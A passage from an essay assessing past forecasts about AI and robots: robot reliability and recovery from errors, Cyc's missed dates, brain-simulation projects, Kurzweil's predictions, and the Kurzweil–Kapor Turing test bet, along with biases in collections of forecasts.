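|---|---|---|---|
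| 90% | 12% | 39% | 68% |
| 95% | 36% | 65% | 86% |
| 99% | 82% | 92% | 98% |

A robot that succeeds at 95 per cent of steps and can undo nine in ten of its failures does better than one that succeeds at 99 per cent and can undo none of them.

Mistakes are usually easier to undo in text than in a kitchen, so *r* in the formula is higher for text. A language model can write ten versions of a paragraph and a person can throw nine away. A programmer can go back to a saved copy. A robot can pick up a towel it has dropped, but it can't mend a broken glass or undo the burn if it spills hot oil on someone.

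Real failures aren't independent either. If dim light causes trouble at every step, a second try will probably fail for the same reason as the first. Holson warned that Physical Intelligence's demonstrations might not work with a different table, different lighting or a different sock.

Generalist has made the most progress on recovery. In April 2026 it reported that its model GEN-1 succeeded 99 per cent of the time on several tasks, including folding boxes and packing phones, where its previous model had averaged 64 per cent. Training for each task took about an hour of robot data. When something knocked a washer loose in its grip, the robot might put the washer down and grip it again, push it partway into a slot for support, or use its other hand. The company says these responses went well beyond the training examples. It also warns that users may not always want a robot to improvise.

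A fast robot that succeeds 99 per cent of the time still fails often. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, or 300 an hour, so it would fail about three times an hour. A factory can tolerate that, because if a person needs a minute to fix each failure, one person could look after at most 20 such robots. Ambi's machines already work in a similar way, dropping a parcel a few times an hour and relying on people to help. Few households would tolerate having to help a robot three times an hour.

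Reliability looks like the most important reason for delay. Holson pointed to Waymo's cars, which took more than a decade to go from road tests to paid rides. He also said that each step towards handling more varied conditions seems to take about ten times as much data. Yet the results of his challenge led him to cut his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. Reliability would no longer be a reason to expect delay if a robot could clear up after dinner in strangers' kitchens 99 times out of 100, without help and without breaking anything.

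### An hour of practice takes an hour

Robots still learn slowly when they have to practice on physical objects. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in three days because the games ran entirely in software, but a robot folding real shirts can work only as fast as the cloth moves.

Testing is slow for the same reason. To be fairly sure that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, an engineer needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At five minutes each, that takes one robot 250 hours, or more than ten days of non-stop work. A hundred robots could do it in two and a half hours. To be equally sure that serious accidents happen less than once in 100,000 hours, the engineer would need about 300,000 hours without one, which would take a thousand robots nearly two weeks. A company with enough robots can therefore get much of the testing time it needs by running them in parallel.

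A model can also train on recorded experience much faster than it was recorded. Generalist says its computers can process 6.85 years of object handling in a day of training, about 2,500 times faster than real time. Once one robot has learned something, a company can copy what it learned to all the others. How well robots will keep learning on the job is less clear. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that the known relationships between data and performance mostly describe training before a robot goes to work, not how a working robot turns each new experience into a lasting skill.

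Hardware development is harder to speed up than software development. To find out whether a new robot finger will last five years, an engineer can run it harder than normal, but that may not wear it out in the same way as normal use. Engineers also have to build each design before they can find its faults and start on the next. Suppose that building and testing take 40 per cent of the time on a robot project. If AI made everything else instantaneous, the project would go only two and a half times as fast. Forecasts that AI will soon speed up its own development therefore apply less directly to robots than to software.

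These obstacles limit how suddenly robots can improve, but not what they can eventually do. They would matter much less if robots could learn to handle cloth, cables and food in simulation, and then do as well on their first real attempt as robots that had practised on real ones. Four-legged robots have already learned to cross rough ground in much the same way.

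## What did the sceptics get right, and did the optimists do any better?

Nearly all the claims scored so far came from sceptics. Several of the optimists they were arguing with had promised results by specific dates, so those promises can be scored too. The sceptics were right about some of the best-known projects of the time.

### Cyc's missed dates

Sceptics often criticised Douglas Lenat's Cyc, a hand-typed store of common sense. Lenat meant the typing to be temporary. According to *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025), he expected that once the program knew enough, it would start to learn by reading ordinary text and would run its own experiments. Kassan collected the dates that Lenat and his company gave.

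| Date | What Lenat expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Cyc holds 30 to 50 per cent of "consensus reality" and learns by reading online | About a million facts and rules, entered by hand |
| 2001 | Human-level breadth and depth of knowledge | Not reached; in 2002 the website still promised "the threshold of success" |
| 2015 | A foundation for true AI, in the best of three outcomes described in 1990 | A company was adapting Cyc for hospitals and banks |

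*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) puts the first decade's work at a person-century, which works out to about 10,000 entries per person per year, or five an hour. Liu reports that by the end Cyc had about 30 million entries and had taken 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or 15,000 entries per person per year at nearly $7 each. If the two counts are comparable, the overall rate was only 50% higher than in the first decade, and it should have been far higher if Cyc had learned to read.

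Cyc did have some uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a version that helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies and could show its reasoning for each choice. Lenat never gave up the larger aim. His light-hearted 2008 article in AI Magazine, "Whatever Happened to AI?", listed ten things that had held the field back, and he was still running the company when he died in 2023.

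Kassan's verdict on Cyc was correct. Lenat was still right that a machine could get most of its knowledge by reading, but he wrongly thought that people had to type in common sense first. A language model starts from random numbers and picks up grammar, facts and common sense from the same text.

### A worm with 300 neurons

Kassan was also right about simulating brains. Biologists had mapped the whole nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with just over 300 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, but, as he pointed out, nobody had a working computer model of it. The human cortex has 100 million times as many neurons.

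A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another or whether it excites or quiets the other. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton University stimulated worm neurons one at a time with light and recorded how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the map, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they aren't wired to.

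Models have improved since. In 2024 a Chinese team connected a simulation of 136 of the worm's neurons to a simulated body, which wriggled towards food along a zigzag path, as real worms do. The team had to adjust the connection strengths until the simulated activity resembled recordings from living worms. Twenty years after Kassan's article, good partial models reproduce some of the worm's behaviour, but there is no complete model.

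Some brain maps are easier to turn into models. Also in 2024, researchers published a map of the nearly 140,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain. A very simple simulation based on this map correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming.

The most ambitious promise came from the Blue Brain project in Lausanne, Switzerland, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram had started in 2005. In July 2009 Markram told a conference that his project could build a human brain in ten years. In 2015 the project published a simulation of a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons, or one for every three million in a human brain. It later modelled larger pieces of rodent brain, but closed at the end of 2024 without coming close to building a human brain.

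Jeff Hawkins, whom Kassan was answering, wanted to find the cortex's method and skip most of its biology. In his 2004 book *On Intelligence* he argued that every part of the cortex does much the same job of storing sequences and predicting what comes next. His company, Numenta, turned this theory into software that was good at spotting unusual patterns in streams of data, such as signs of a failing computer server, but this work did not lead to human-level intelligence.

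Yet Hawkins was right that prediction is important. Large language models also learn by predicting what comes next, though their developers did not need his theory of the cortex.

A philosophical argument can also imply a forecast about which approach to AI will work. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) finds one in the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room". Searle imagined himself in a locked room, following written instructions to answer questions in Chinese without understanding a word, and concluded that a computer program doesn't understand anything either. He was careful to set no limit on what a program could do. But if brains understand, programs don't, and understanding is hard to fake, then a team using brain-like parts should have a better chance of passing the Turing test than a team using ordinary computers.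 In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues thought it too early to judge this forecast. Teams using ordinary computers have since got much further than those using brain-like parts.

### Kurzweil's 172 statements

Ray Kurzweil made enough dated predictions for outsiders to assess his record. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he made predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Armstrong and colleagues broke the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers to assess in random order. A statement counted as true if it had happened by 2011. Each volunteer assessed at least ten statements, and one assessed all of them.

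| Verdict | Share of 531 assessments |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Could not be classified | 11% |

That makes 42 per cent true or weakly true. In his own reviews, Kurzweil scored himself 102 out of 108 (94 per cent) and 127 out of 147 (86 per cent). A second group of volunteers, who did not work from a random list, were harsher than the first and marked 57 per cent false or weakly false.

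Whether 42 per cent is good depends on how likely the statements looked in 1999, and nobody recorded that. Armstrong and colleagues found it impressive because many of the statements were specific. One was that people would be combining idle computers on the internet into virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. They admitted that their judgement was subjective and hard to make in hindsight.

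Kurzweil's longer-range predictions were less accurate. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong repeated the exercise on 105 statements about 2019, this time with 34 volunteers, and more than half of their verdicts were an outright "false".

His predictions about computing power held up best. In 2002 he estimated the brain's capacity as

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections each × 200 operations a second = 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

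and expected ordinary silicon chips to reach it before 2020. The fastest supercomputer passed that figure in 2013. But in the same essay he called it "conservative" to expect scanners the size of blood cells to be travelling through the brain's capillaries within 20 to 25 years. That would be 2027 at the latest, and no such scanner is close.

Armstrong and colleagues separate Kurzweil's good models from his bad ones by asking whether each would still hold if history had gone a little differently. It is hard to think of a small change that would have stopped computers from getting faster, provided an industrial civilisation still existed to build them. But Kurzweil also proposed a law covering the pace of biological evolution and of all technology, and a few meteor impacts or a worse Black Death could have enormously shifted the dates of those developments. They conclude that his extrapolation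 of computing trends deserves more attention than his personal judgement.

### A bet on the Turing test

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice. The bet is a year too early to count as a mid-2000s claim, but it shows both camps' reasoning better than most claims from that period.

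In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Kapor could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because he thought these mainly required remembering facts. He thought fooling a smart judge would be harder, because people have bodies, senses and feelings, and a judge can ask about any of them. He also argued that most of what people know about such experience is tacit and never written down, so a machine that had read a whole library would still lack it. He expected a judge to easily pick out such a machine as an "idiot savant".

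Kapor, in *Why I Think I Will Win*, added that computers seem smarter by comparison when the people judging them have a low opinion of human beings. Kurzweil, in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, answered the point about bodies by saying that machines would have them too, real or virtual.

Kurzweil mainly argued that scientists would work out how each region of the brain operates and recreate it in a machine. The machine would then need an education. Once it had mastered basic language, it could read all of human literature and millions of web pages. Lenat's plan followed the same order, but began with people typing in knowledge instead of with brain science. Both men foresaw that machines would learn by reading, and both thought machines would have to acquire language some other way first.

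The rules in Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, are much stricter than those of any test a machine has passed. Three judges each chat by text with one computer and three people, for two hours apiece, which adds up to 24 hours of interviews. All four candidates may invent a life story. The computer has to do two things:

- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human;
- look human enough in the judges' rankings. Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's middle rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

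The second condition is odd because even a flawless imitation could fail it. A fourth person in the computer's place would finish among the top two of four about half the time, or slightly more because ties count as a pass. Each session has at least three such trials, but under the rules a committee settles the details, apparently including how many the computer has to pass. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their representatives, each have a seat on the committee and together choose the third member.

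Alan Turing's own 1950 forecast was far less demanding. He expected that by about 2000 a computer would fool an average questioner 30 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled a third of the judges at an event in London. But according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil himself found the chatbot lacking and expected a long run of dubious claims before a computer genuinely passed the test.

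The five-minute experiment in which GPT-4.5 beat real people was more careful. Jones and Bergen ran two trials on separate groups for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), and registered their plans beforehand so that they couldn't change the measure of success later. Participants had to pick the person out of a pair, so a machine indistinguishable from a person would score 50 per cent.

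| System | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a humanlike character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, given the same instructions | 56% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a character to play | 21% |

GPT-4o did no better than a sixty-year-old program that mostly turns the user's words into questions. That makes sense if participants were looking for signs of a person rather than signs of intelligence, because a polite, well-informed assistant is easy to recognise as a machine. It also means that a low score on this kind of test is weak evidence about ability.

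Rao reported in *AI has passed the Turing test* (June 2026) that two language models had convinced people they were human. That fairly summarises the five-minute test, but it doesn't settle the bet, which gives each judge two hours with every candidate. The judges will also presumably know more about how to catch a machine than most participants did. In two hours they could check whether a candidate's story stays consistent, or teach the candidate something and see whether the candidate remembers it.

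The bet is still open. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 525 people have answered Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), and together they gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, an AI centre at the University of Cambridge, says the field largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago. The bet's rules still provide for a final session in 2029.

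Kapor was right that machines lack human experience and that much of that experience is never stated. But a machine doesn't need to have felt a toothache to describe one, because thousands of people have described theirs. Kapor may still win the bet, since it is much harder to describe human experience convincingly for two hours when questioned by an expert. Kurzweil wrote that no set of tricks simpler than human intelligence could pass a properly designed test. If a model passes in time for him to win the bet but still struggles to learn from experience on the job, he will have been right about the date but wrong that passing requires the full range of human intelligence.

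### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Lenat, Markram and Kurzweil were all experts of a kind, and each was too optimistic about something. Kapor and Kassan worked in software, but neither was an AI researcher. It would be useful to know whether experts generally make better predictions than non-experts.

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala examined a database of 257 published predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. According to the 2014 paper summarising the results, experts disagreed with one another about as much as non-experts did, with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years respectively, leaving out dates after 2100. More than a third of all the predictions put the arrival of AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern, which suggests that many people had picked a length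 of time they were comfortable with instead of working out a date.

Armstrong and colleagues found no sign of one popular suspicion, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

Armstrong and colleagues thought the forecasters' poor record was to be expected. Research on expertise finds that people judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Someone forecasting human-level AI gets no such feedback. They also distinguished progress that needs hard work, which managers can often schedule, from progress that needs a new idea, which nobody can schedule. As an example of the second kind, they gave the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem open since the nineteenth century, and asked how anyone could predict when it would be solved.

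Good credentials could even make a bad forecast look reliable. Four people with outstanding records in mathematics and computing wrote the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth project, which broke the problem into sensible parts, including language and machines that improve themselves. They expected ten people to make significant progress on at least one of these parts in a summer. Armstrong and colleagues wrote that this would have seemed the most reliable estimate available, yet it was wildly wrong.

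Long before his 2007 paper on the frame problem, Hubert Dreyfus seemed much less likely to be right. He was a philosopher with no background in computing, and his 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, was rude. But in it he wrote that computers would have trouble with ambiguous language, that people recognise objects by unconscious processes, and that AI kept going through a cycle of early success, grand claims and disappointment. Armstrong and colleagues called these predictions "astoundingly prescient" for their time, and right for the right reasons. They thought he went too far when he wrote that computers might be near the limit of what they could do, and that in the long run people should think about non-digital machines.

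That is generous to Dreyfus, but not unfair. He said which things would be hard, and for decades those were the things that went badly. He deserves more credit for that than someone who rejects every forecast, which looks wise as long as progress is slow. Anyone who had done so with the forecasts in the database would have been right about all those whose dates had passed by 2012. Dreyfus gets less credit in 2026 than he did in 2014, though, because digital computers now handle ambiguous sentences well.

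### What gets into a collection

The verdict on Dreyfus changed depending on when his claims were judged, and this affects sceptics and optimists differently. A forecast that something will never happen stands until the thing happens, and is false from then on. A forecast with a date fails if the date passes first, even if the thing happens a year later. In December 2011, most of the mid-2000s claims scored here would have counted as true so far, while Lenat's dated forecasts had already failed. Other people have since reached Cyc's goal of broad general knowledge by another method, about twenty years after 2001.

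The choice of period matters as much. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes several from the field's early years. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Anyone who collected forecasts from those years would conclude that the optimists were badly wrong and Dreyfus was right. The years from 2003 to 2009 are about the worst period for sceptics, because they come just before the biggest advance in the field's history.

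There is also *survivorship bias*, which means judging a whole group by the members that remain in view. People repeat forecasts that failed spectacularly and forget dull ones that were correct. Suppose that 70 of 100 forecasts were right, and that a collector keeps 80 per cent of the failures but only 10 per cent of the successes. The collection will contain 24 failures and 7 successes, so forecasters will seem to be wrong 77 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 30 per cent.

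Some collections select in this way openly. The Archive lists only forecasts that have failed or are still open, so the failure rate among its settled forecasts is 100 per cent by design. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) does count successes, but it logs the "loudest" predictions, which are seldom modest. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions. One had come true, the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Five cases are too few to support conclusions about forecasters in general.

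The eleven claims scored here have the same weakness, because choosing clear claims leaves out the many people who said something vague or nothing at all. Some of the claims are also easy to find today because later writers quoted them as mistakes. For example, Levy and Murnane's claim about left turns became famous only after a self-driving car had made one.

Hindsight makes this worse. Once something has happened, it is hard to remember how unlikely it looked. Armstrong and colleagues point out that people even misremember their own forecasts as correct, and recommend relying on what the forecaster wrote at the time and ignoring later explanations. They apply this to Dreyfus, who afterwards denied having said that AI's goals were impossible.

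The best protection against choosing forecasts in hindsight is a set that was collected before the results were known and then published in full. Roger Moore's speech surveys come closest here. They include Kurzweil's predictions alongside the researchers' own, and both camps made mistakes. Kurzweil was wrong about dictation, and many of the researchers were wrong about n-grams.
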